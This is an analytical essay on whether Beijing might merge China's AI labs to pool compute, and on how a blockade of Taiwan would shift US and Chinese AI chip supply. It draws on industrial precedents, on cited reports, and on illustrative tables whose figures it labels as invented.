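- Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan, about €15 billion, in the year to March 2026, much of it in cloud computing and data centres. Tencent announced a nearly threefold increase in its own investments, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.
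- Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia worth about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.
- Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.
- DeepSeek has about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors. It has Nvidia chips as well.
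- Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, a twentieth of what ByteDance might spend in a year. Zhipu, another independent lab, is much closer to Moonshot's size than to ByteDance's.

The figures for Meituan, DeepSeek and Moonshot come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). These numbers can't be added together, but the big internet companies clearly have far more money for chips than the independent labs do. A national merger would mostly mean taking chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which also need them for recommendations, advertising and cloud customers.

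Their American rivals have much more computing power. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about three-fifths of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

### What pooling would add

Suppose China has five labs with 1 unit of compute each, and the strongest American lab has 10 units. The largest project any Chinese lab can run is then a tenth the size of the American lab's largest. If the five labs merge, they can run a project half the size of the American lab's largest, although China still has 5 units in total.

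| Case | China's largest project | China's total | Rival's largest project | China's largest as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate labs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Labs lend half their chips to a joint project | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| Full merger | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Full merger, but a fifth of the chips don't work with the rest | 4 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Full merger, then new US controls remove a third of China's compute | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 33% |
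| Full merger, and three American labs of 10 units also merge | 5 | 5 | 30 | 17% |

In the last case, China's largest project is still bigger relative to the largest American project than it was before anyone merged, but the gap between the two has grown from 9 units to 25.

The example overstates the gain from merging because it assumes the five labs are equal. If one company already had 2 of the 5 units, merging would make the largest Chinese project two and a half times as large, instead of five times. ByteDance's spending suggests the real split is uneven in this way.

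Mixed hardware would also reduce the gain from merging. Cunningham explains that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers use different software, communication systems and number formats, so engineers can't simply combine their chips in one training run. They could still use matching chips for the main run and give the rest separate work, such as experiments or serving users.

A bigger cluster would mostly make training faster. Cunningham estimates that the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 90 days on 27,000 of Huawei's newest chips, 49 days on 50,000, and 30 days on 81,000. If Chinese labs wanted to train a much larger model than K3, they might be unable to do it without pooling their chips.

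But the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model. Most of the rest goes on trying out designs and data, training small versions and refining the result. Separate labs waste effort at this stage because each repeats experiments that have already failed elsewhere. If the five labs in the example together spend 4 of their 5 units this way, and a quarter of that work repeats what another lab has done, then sharing results would free 1 unit, as much as one whole lab has, without moving any chips.

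Chinese labs already share some of their methods. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model's weights, rivals can study the model's design, but they don't learn which ideas failed or how the lab prepared its training data. An order to share methods would help most by giving them that information.

A merger could also make secrets easier to keep. The DeepSeek transcript became public because the company was raising money, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had spent about four hours answering investors' questions. A state project would not need such meetings. But labs that publish their weights and trail the Americans by several months have fewer secrets worth stealing than OpenAI does.

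### What a merger would cost

The first loss from a merger is time. Suppose the labs work at half speed for six months while managers combine teams, software and data centres, losing three months of progress. If the merged lab is then a quarter faster than the separate labs would have been, it needs another 12 months to catch up, so the merger yields no net progress until 18 months after it started.

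This matters because Chinese leaders frightened enough to merge the country's AI labs would probably think they had little time. If they expected the decisive moment within a year, a merger on these assumptions would leave them further behind when it came. To avoid that, they would have to start well before they were sure of the danger or find a less disruptive form of pooling.

A merger would also reduce the number of approaches that Chinese researchers try. If each of five labs has a one-in-five chance of finding an important new method in a given year, and their chances are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A merged lab that backed only two of the five approaches would have a 36 per cent chance. If it backed all five, it would be running several labs under one name and would lose much of the gain from concentration.

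The state would also have to know which labs to include. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, so a national project formed in 2022 would have missed it. New competitors keep arriving. Osawa reports in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own large models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

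To merge the labs, Beijing would also have to deal with their owners. Moonshot's last funding round valued it at $35 billion, Zhipu has sold shares in Hong Kong, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Beijing could buy these shareholders out, which would be expensive, or force them out, which would make it harder for the next Chinese start-up to raise money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the smaller ones depend heavily on investors.

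Founders and researchers hold shares too. Some would leave if a merger made their shares worthless or made them work under officials they disliked. Beijing could stop them from going abroad, but they might still move to another industry or put less effort into their work. There is little evidence on how many would do either.

If a merged lab kept all its chips at one site, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, saboteurs would have a single target. The lab could avoid most of this risk by leaving the data centres where they are, although an attacker could still reach several sites at once through the shared network and software.

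The most damaging consequence of a merger could be the American reaction. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, but it would find sales to a national AI project hard to approve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual sales may be far lower. Even so, a tighter American policy could greatly reduce China's computing power, and a merger would add none to make up for the loss.

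### The argument over a single Western project

Hadshar and Davidson (2024) ask the same question about the West in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a paper for the research group Forethought that compares one centralised project with several competing ones. A single project could pool compute and would give spies fewer ways in, but it could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. The effect on the race with China is unclear, since a larger American lead might make racing seem pointless to Beijing or push it to try harder.

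They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad, though they stress their uncertainty. Their main reason is that it would give too few people too much power. That reason applies poorly to China, because the Communist Party wants control over powerful technology and would see concentration as a benefit, provided the project stayed loyal. Xi might still worry about creating an organisation whose director understood the country's most powerful technology better than his supervisors did.

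Apart from the objection about power, the main arguments against centralising are that it adds bureaucracy, reduces variety and prompts the rival to respond. All three apply to China, though the US response might hurt it less if Washington had already done most of what it could to restrict Chinese AI.

Some critics of the paper expect a central project to slow progress badly and think the paper pays too little attention to how well officials would run it. Others think each additional project adds another chance that somebody builds an AI nobody can control, which favours having only one. The security benefit of merging is also disputed, because a government that can protect several projects well doesn't need to merge them to keep spies out. China, with its large security services, could presumably guard more than one company.

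This debate relies mostly on general principles because no country has merged leading AI labs. China's experience in other industries provides more concrete evidence.

### China's earlier mergers and national projects

The usual model for a Chinese crash programme is "two bombs, one satellite", the name for the country's nuclear and space projects of the 1950s to 1970s. From 1962, a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries and research institutes to supply people and materials. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years. The satellite was slower, with 12 years between Mao Zedong's call for one in 1958 and its launch in 1970.

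These programmes show that Beijing can concentrate scarce experts on a clear goal. But they didn't involve mergers, because China had no competing bomb companies. Their goal also stayed the same. A hydrogen bomb was as useful in 1967 as it would have been in 1965, whereas an AI model that matches today's best American one will be out of date within a year.

Beijing has merged competitors in other industries. In 2000 it split its state train maker into two companies so that they would compete, and they ended up undercutting each other for contracts abroad. Beijing announced in December 2014 that they would merge again, and by June 2015 they had become CRRC, the world's largest train maker. The merger ended the price war, but its purpose was to win export orders, so it is weak evidence about how merging AI labs would affect research. It also made CRRC an easy target for foreign restrictions,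 and in 2019 Congress barred American cities from using federal transit money to buy trains from Chinese state-owned companies.

The shipbuilding merger took longer. Beijing split the industry in 1999 and merged the two resulting state groups in 2019, but their main listed companies did not combine until 2025. Ownership at the top can change within months while the businesses underneath stay separate for years.

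A merger of China's AI labs need not be permanent, since the state has broken up national companies and merged them again when its priorities changed. But those reversals were slow. The train makers were apart for 15 years and the shipbuilders for 20. Beijing also owned all of these companies, whereas with the AI labs it would have to deal with private and foreign shareholders.

The closest precedent in AI is a deal that fell through. In 2025 Hygon, which designs AI chips, agreed to take over Sugon, which makes servers. The deal looked easy because Sugon had helped to create Hygon and was still its largest shareholder, with 27.96 per cent (Zhang, 2025, *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal*). The companies abandoned it on 9 December 2025. *Hygon–Sugon mega merger collapses in China's compute sector* (Li, 2025) describes it as the biggest planned consolidation in Chinese computing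 power.

Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025) reports that the chip company and its target, Sugon, blamed market changes and the complexity of the deal, which valued Sugon at $16 billion. TrendForce's *China A-Share Firms Reportedly Scrap 20+ M&A Deals in Nov–Dec* (2025) counts more than 20 deals that Chinese companies abandoned in about six weeks, several of them in the chip industry.

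Beijing could probably have forced the Hygon deal through if it had cared enough. It didn't, which suggests that in 2025 it was not in a hurry to consolidate the industry that supplies its AI labs. Merging ByteDance's AI business with Alibaba's would be far more complicated.

The state has put more effort into chipmaking machines, where it chose coordination over merger. In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine (reprinted in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names, using parts from older ASML models.

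The prototype chipmaking machine came out of a six-year government effort in which Huawei coordinates companies and state research institutes, according to StratNews Global's *China’s Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*. These organizations have remained separate. The government wants the machine to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to NewsX. Either date would be earlier than many analysts expected, but too late to affect the AI race if it is decided in 2027.

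Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that Huawei keeps its teams isolated from one another, and that many staff sleep at work during the week. If officials ran a merged AI lab with the same secrecy, researchers might learn less about each other's work than they now do from reading rival companies' papers.

### What Beijing has done with its AI labs

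By early December 2026, Beijing had not publicly proposed or ordered a merger of its leading AI labs, though it had taken several smaller steps to steer them.

Some of these concern compute. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, which pushed customers towards Huawei and its domestic competitors. Local governments also give away computing power. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, describes a technology park near Beijing where the city offers companies free compute worth tens of millions of dollars. Xi visited it in February 2026 and praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects.

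According to the leaked transcript, Liang described DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips as an allocation. That could mean officials are rationing Huawei's output, or only that Huawei can't supply all its customers and is choosing among them.

Other measures make people, companies and technology less likely to leave the country, but they don't bring rival labs together. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

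The clearest case of pooling involves data. In October 2026 the government launched China National Data Group, a central state-owned company backed by state telecoms and power companies. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* reports that the company will combine data now scattered across regions and industries. AI companies could then train on data that none of them could collect alone, while remaining competitors.

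Officials also supervise the labs as a group. The AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a body founded by the Chinese state, visited Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and three security companies in 2026 to examine how they manage risk. The details of the visits are fairly ordinary and mostly concern safety checks and common rules, though *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) presents them as a sweeping inspection that shows Beijing's urgency.

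*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls that approach "managed pluralism". The phrase fits these measures well, because Beijing sets the direction and supplies data, money and some chips, while the companies compete to build the models. Beijing could be preparing a merger in secret, but the entry of new companies suggests that it isn't.

### Would partial pooling do as well?

Beijing could get much of the benefit of a merger without one, most simply by sending more chips to the strongest lab. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for most of a year, could support a project on the scale of Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of its best training chip, the Ascend 950DT, in 2026. By Cunningham's estimate, between a sixth and a third of them would be enough for one such project. If the chosen lab did poorly, officials could send the next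 batch to another.

They could also make labs report failed experiments to a shared archive. But a company forced to give its best ideas to competitors has a reason to hand them over late, or to spend less on finding them. This problem is the best argument for a full merger, because people who share an employer and a bonus have less reason to hide things from each other. The state could reduce the problem by rewarding disclosures with chips, which every Chinese lab wants.

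A joint training run would go further. Several labs could lend chips and staff for six months, and each could then build its own products on the resulting model. They would have to agree on one design and one kind of chip, and the most capable lab would probably feel it was helping the others catch up. Still, each lab could take its chips back afterwards. A full merger would be harder to reverse, because the government could set up new companies within a year but couldn't recreate teams whose members had left.

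The threshold for preventive attack also applies to merging labs, though the numbers are much smaller. Suppose American domination would mean a loss of 100. Partial pooling would cause a loss of 0.5 and lower the risk of domination by 1.5 percentage points, while a full merger would cause a loss of 2 and lower the risk by 2.5 points. Either is better than doing nothing. But compared with partial pooling, a full merger reduces the expected loss from domination by only 1 more and causes an additional loss of 1.5, so partial pooling is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and a leader who thought that only one enormous training run could keep China in the race would put the benefit of a full merger much higher.

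Tighter American chip controls would also make a full merger more attractive, even if Chinese leaders were no more afraid of superintelligence than before. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad and buy H200s, and a national project would put that access at risk. If Washington refused most licences under the November rule and stopped the H200 sales, Beijing would have less to lose by provoking the United States and more reason to ration the chips that remained.

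## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to each side's AI

A merger would only redistribute the chips China already has, whereas a move on Taiwan would change how many the United States can get. Beijing could try to seize the island's fabs and run them itself, or it could try to keep their chips from American companies. Seizing the fabs is worthwhile only if they still work afterwards. Denying the chips to the United States doesn't require a landing, because Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out.

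### Why captured fabs would probably stop

TSMC depends on other countries' tools and materials. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, lists the main ones: American or British software for designing the chips, lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and light-sensitive coatings and other special chemicals from a handful of mostly Japanese companies.

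Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the company needs constant contact with suppliers abroad. He had an obvious reason to make an invasion sound pointless, but Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, agrees that keeping the fabs running without imported parts, gases, chemicals and maintenance would be extraordinarily difficult (Hunter, 2023, *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*).

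If Chinese troops captured TSMC's main site undamaged, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could stop supplying it at once. The fabs might run on stored chemicals until those ran out or a machine needed a part that nobody would sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that China could not operate the fabs. China has since built a prototype lithography machine, but even if it works, China would still need Japanese chemicals and American software.

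China would also need TSMC's engineers. Collins and Erickson expect that some would refuse to work for Beijing and that others might quietly sabotage equipment. Production could suffer even if nobody broke a machine, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip and output depends on thousands of people doing precise work well. Many TSMC executives are American citizens or have children who are, and they might try to leave.

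China could still learn something from capturing TSMC, because much of the company's advantage comes from its engineers' knowledge. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, argues that China would probably gain little, because it would struggle to win the engineers' cooperation after a war.

A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded Taiwan, so that Beijing would see no point in invading. A reply in the next issue objected that Washington would be telling Taiwan, its partner, that it was ready to destroy the industry that makes Taiwan economically important. The threat would also fail to deter a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI, because destroying the fabs would do that.

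### Taking control of TSMC without an invasion

Collins and Erickson think Beijing might do better by frightening TSMC's owners into selling. In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It requires aircraft to land at a Chinese airport first and ships to stop for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies away, Taiwan runs short of food and fuel, and the White House declines to send forces through the exercise zones.

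All this time, Xi keeps the fabs working. He assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and so are the coal and gas shipments for the power stations that serve the fabs. By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale goes through. The stake would cost about $153 billion, down from $357 billion before the exercises.

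In this scenario, foreign suppliers never have a clear moment to stop deliveries, which avoids the main problem with an invasion. Their governments might not make them stop even after the sale, because a ban on tools for TSMC would also cut off chips for Apple, Nvidia and much of the world's electronics industry. Beijing could keep selling chips to American companies and decide how many each one got.

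But Collins and Erickson call this a low-probability scenario, and Taiwan and its partners could do a lot to block it. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share", which would let it veto a sale. American courts and regulators could try to cancel share sales that China had obtained by threats. Washington could embargo supplies to the company or break the cordon by force.

The scenario dates from 2023, and the United States now depends on TSMC much more for AI. American officials who feared losing the AI race would be unlikely to stand by for three months while China took over the company that makes their chips. The plan works only if the United States stays passive, and a Chinese leader who feared American ambition in AI would have little reason to expect that.

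Beijing could also use military pressure to bargain for concessions on chips instead of trying to capture Taiwan's fabs. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that China might impose a blockade or seize outlying islands, then ask for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology in a settlement. If American leaders didn't yet consider AI decisive, they might agree without demanding much in return. Such a deal would help China's AI more than captured fabs would, but Beijing would be creating a military crisis to get something it could also seek through trade talks.

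### How much American AI depends on Taiwan

Cutting off America's chip supply would be a better use of force, because the United States depends on Taiwan at three stages of production. The first is making the processors. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips.

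Most, but not all, of that production is in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, but they still have to be shipped to Taiwan for advanced packaging, a speaker told a Taipei supply-chain forum in June (Taipei Times, 2026). Nearly every major AI chip needs TSMC's packaging method. A blockade could therefore trap Arizona-made chips in Taiwan or leave them unpackaged and unusable in the United States.

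Taiwanese companies also build many of the servers that hold the chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. AMD's rival system uses Taiwanese firms for packaging and server assembly, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make the first chip it designed.

Trade figures show only part of this dependence. The United States imported $653 billion of data-centre equipment in 2025, according to *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing. About $159 billion came from Taiwan and $142 billion from Mexico, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Surge in US Data Center Equipment Imports Redefines Global Supply Chain*. Taiwan's share was about a quarter, but many of the servers from Mexico probably also contain processors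 made in Taiwan.

A cutoff would also leave American companies with expensive data centres and few chips to put in them. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* cites an estimate that servers make up 52 per cent of a data centre's cost, and puts chips at up to 87 per cent of the value of an AI server. Together, these figures imply that chips in the servers account for up to about 45 per cent of a data centre's cost.

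Memory production depends less on Taiwan. Three companies dominate the market. The two largest, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean and could keep production going during a blockade if the fighting didn't spread. The third, Micron, is American but has a plant in Taiwan. However, AI companies can't use memory without processors.

### What other factories could replace, and when

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC is building capacity outside Taiwan for several of these generations, but most of it is still to come.

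| Site | What it makes or will make | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre chips | In production |
| Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Third quarter of 2027 |
| New York, GlobalFoundries | Silicon bases for advanced packaging | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre chips | Machines arrive from September 2027 |
| Texas, proposed | 2-nanometre or newer chips | 2031 |

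Chen (2026) gives the dates for the Arizona machines in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus* gives the production dates for the second Arizona fab and for Texas. TSMC hasn't committed to building the Texas fab. By 2031 that fab would be at least a generation behind Taiwan, where TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025.

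The New York plant would do only part of the packaging. It will make interposers, the silicon bases that connect processors to memory. The agreement doesn't cover the remaining steps of attaching the parts, mounting them and testing the result, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July 2026 and scheduled a fifth phase in Arizona to break ground on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). But it has 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in progress in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan has also debated limiting how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be, which would keep the newest technology at home.

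The Trump administration wants 40 per cent of chip manufacturing in the United States by 2028. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls this demand counterproductive and expects the move to take decades. Hsiao also doubts that chipmaking in Arizona will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because of labour and water shortages.

In an emergency, American companies couldn't simply order more chips from existing factories. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have run at or above full capacity since late 2025, and that the company has put off maintenance to increase output. A new fab takes two to four years to build. Samsung and Intel could take some orders, but adapting a chip to another company's process also takes years.

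Nobody knows how long a full recovery would take. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate seems too short given how long it takes to build a fab, unless the other companies already have most of the equipment they need.

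### What a cutoff would leave running

A blockade would stop new chips from arriving, but data centres in Virginia and Texas would keep running on the chips they already had, which would become more valuable. CNAS found that Nvidia's H100, a chip from the early 2020s, costs more to rent in 2026 than it did several years earlier. Meta has decided to run some of its older data centres longer than planned because it can't get new servers fast enough.

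To use invented numbers, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and adds 100 a year, 90 of them through Taiwan. China has 15 units and adds 15 a year from its own fabs. After a cutoff, the United States adds only 10 a year, so the gap of 85 units shrinks by 5 a year and China needs 17 years to close it.

If China's annual additions instead double each year, it draws level with the United States early in the fourth year. It adds 15 units in the first year, 30 in the second and 60 in the third, which brings its total to 120, while the United States has 130. Whether a blockade brings parity in three years or 17 therefore depends on how fast China's own chip industry grows.

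The war could also cut China off from foreign tools and parts. If its output then halved every year, all its future production would add up to only 15 units. China would never have more than 30 units, and the United States would still have over 100.

### The same calculation with real figures

The AI Index put the world's AI compute at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Nvidia's 2026 chips add about 23 million. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. If American companies hold 70 per cent of the total, they will start 2027 with about 28 million H100-equivalents and will be adding 16 million a year.

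China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count, excluding chips its companies rent abroad. At its 2026 rate, Huawei adds roughly 0.88 million a year, which brings the total to about 2.7 million by the start of 2027. The table shows what would happen if a blockade began then. American companies might keep a tenth of their supply, or none of it, since chips made in Arizona need to be packaged in Taiwan.

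| Case | American additions a year | Chinese output | When China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, a tenth of American supply survives | 1.6 million | Flat | Never |
| Cutoff, no American supply survives | None | Flat | 29 years |
| Cutoff, a tenth of American supply survives | 1.6 million | Doubles yearly | 5.2 years |
| Cutoff, no American supply survives | None | Doubles yearly | 4.9 years |
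| Cutoff, and China loses foreign tools and parts | None | Halves yearly | Never |
| No cutoff | 16 million | Doubles yearly | 7.3 years |

These rough figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves in 2026, and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's count may already include some of Huawei's 2026 chips. But China's starting point has little effect on when it would catch up. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a Japanese bank, gives China 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States 75 per cent. If China started with that fifth of the American total instead of a tenth, and its output doubled every year, it would draw level only about six weeks sooner.

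China's growth rate matters far more, and doubling output every year for five years would be hard. In the fifth year Huawei would have to produce 14 million H100-equivalents, 16 times its 2026 output. It nearly doubled the number of chips it made between 2025 and 2026, but partly by drawing on a stockpile of foreign memory that a war would stop it from refilling.

The last row weakens the case for a blockade as a way to catch up. If China could double its output every year while American additions stayed flat, it would draw level in a little over seven years without a blockade, and a blockade would save only about two of those years. If China couldn't expand that quickly, a blockade wouldn't produce parity for decades, if at all.

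But annual American additions will probably grow, and a blockade would be most effective at stopping that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If American compute would otherwise triple again in 2027, a blockade that spared a tenth of the 2026 supply would leave it nearly two-thirds smaller at the end of that year. If American companies would otherwise add only another 16 million, the reduction would be a third. A blockade could slow the United States a great deal, even though China would remain far behind.

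The slowdown might affect the leading American labs much less. Epoch AI notes that they don't use much of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly a seventh of the AI compute that American companies owned. Washington could give one lab several times more compute without new chips by taking it from advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. It would be more likely to do so in a war, so a blockade could lead to the American merger that Beijing has most reason to fear.

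### What China would lose

China would also run short of chips. About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had rented, bought or smuggled. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop the legal sales, close the rented data centres to Chinese customers and try much harder to catch smugglers. *Taiwan war timelines* argues that the United States might therefore keep a good part of its advantage, though its author calls the analysis mostly speculation.

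China's own fabs would be harder to stop because they are on the mainland. But they use foreign machines, and the companies that made those machines would no longer supply parts or send engineers. If China used cyberattacks to disable Intel's and TSMC's American plants, the United States could do the same to Chinese ones. If nobody were making advanced chips, the country with more of them already installed would be ahead.

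Some Americans expect China to fare better than the United States if Taiwan's chips are lost. At a congressional hearing in 2025, the economist Samuel Hammond warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a global depression. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* suggests that Beijing might accept a depression if it emerged with a lasting advantage in AI. Hammond reasons that China has the factories in which advanced AI could produce growth, while American jobs are mostly in services that AI will make cheaper.

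That argument is about who would benefit from AI once it existed, and it doesn't explain how China would build it first with a tenth of the compute. The depression would also hit the companies and local governments that pay for China's chips. Vision of Humanity reports an estimate that a blockade would shrink China's economy by 7 per cent in the first year. China could still gain an advantage over ten or 15 years if its chip industry recovered faster than America's, but a leader who thought the race would end in 2028 could hardly rely on that.

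### Is the window closing?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), of the Washington research centres CSIS and Georgetown University's CSET, make the best-developed case for denial in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They argue that cutting off Taiwan will hurt American AI less as TSMC builds more abroad, so a Chinese leader who means to do it has a reason to act soon. They think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

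The political calendar adds to their concern. Xi wants the PLA to be ready by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. If Chinese leaders also decided that American companies were close to AGI, several reasons for acting would coincide.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict an attack. They say politics will matter more to Beijing than chips, and they list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a weak economy and the PLA's corruption and lack of recent combat experience. They also think Beijing may be betting that the talk of AGI is overblown, since it has put so much effort into practical uses of AI such as robotics. Their argument applies only if Beijing changes its mind about AGI.

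Cutting off Taiwan's chips would help China less as TSMC moves production to Arizona, but that move is slow. TSMC originally planned for Arizona to hold 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, has said this will be hard to achieve, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If Arizona did reach that share, and American companies got the same proportion of their AI chips from it, they would still get about 4.8 million H100-equivalents a year during a blockade, at 2026 rates. That is over five times Huawei's 2026 output, so a blockade would by then do much less for China.

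Meanwhile, China's position should improve. Its chip industry is growing, and its own lithography machines may be ready between 2028 and 2030, around the time Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect American dependence to start easing. A blockade in 2027 would hurt American AI more than one in 2030, but China would also have less memory, fewer machines and a greater need for foreign chips in 2027. It isn't obvious which of these changes matters more to Beijing. If Hsiao is right that Arizona won't matter before the race is decided, Beijing has even less reason to hurry.

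Hsiao mainly argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. This is compatible with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, because she is answering the claim that China wants TSMC's factories, while they worry that China wants to deprive America of them.

The proposal she cites, to keep Chinese companies from using overseas foundries, could be preparation for a war or blockade, but ordinary industrial policy would explain it at least as well. The proposal would send more orders to Chinese fabs, which Beijing has wanted for years. China wouldn't be giving up very much, because American rules already keep TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers. Regulators are still considering the proposal.

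### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack because destroying it would hurt everyone. The oldest version of the claim relies on China's need for Taiwanese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts that this need would make a war more damaging for China but doubts that it would prevent one. It expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the damage to China's economy.

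Export controls have weakened this form of the shield, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out. A Chinese company that can't buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if TSMC stops making them. Stratechery proposes reversing this by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and have their own made at TSMC, while banning the sale of chipmaking machines to China. It argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of operation.

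CNAS objects to chip sales for a different reason. Supply is so tight that every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American company. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its newest chips, which OpenAI and Google had ordered. Selling China enough chips to make it dependent on them would therefore slow American AI and strengthen China's. The sales might still be worthwhile if they prevented a war, but Beijing could buy the chips and keep building its own chip industry.

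The other form of the shield depends on America's need for the chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen this shield by giving the United States a larger interest in Taiwan's security. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, considers that interest dangerous. He thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and that protecting factories in Taiwan is no reason to fight one.

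American dependence on Taiwan's chips makes the island a more tempting target for a Chinese leader worried about AI, because a blockade would do more damage to American AI, but it also makes American intervention more likely. As production moves to Arizona, Beijing will have less reason to attack over AI, but Washington may also become less willing to defend Taiwan if China attacks for other reasons.

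## What a blockade or invasion would cost: war games and economic models

The earlier examples of the threshold for attacking assumed that an attack would bring China an expected loss of 40, on a scale where American domination was a loss of 100. War games and economic models give a better idea of what Beijing would be risking. They don't produce a single number, because nobody can put sunk ships, lost exports and fear of AI into the same units.

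### Invasion

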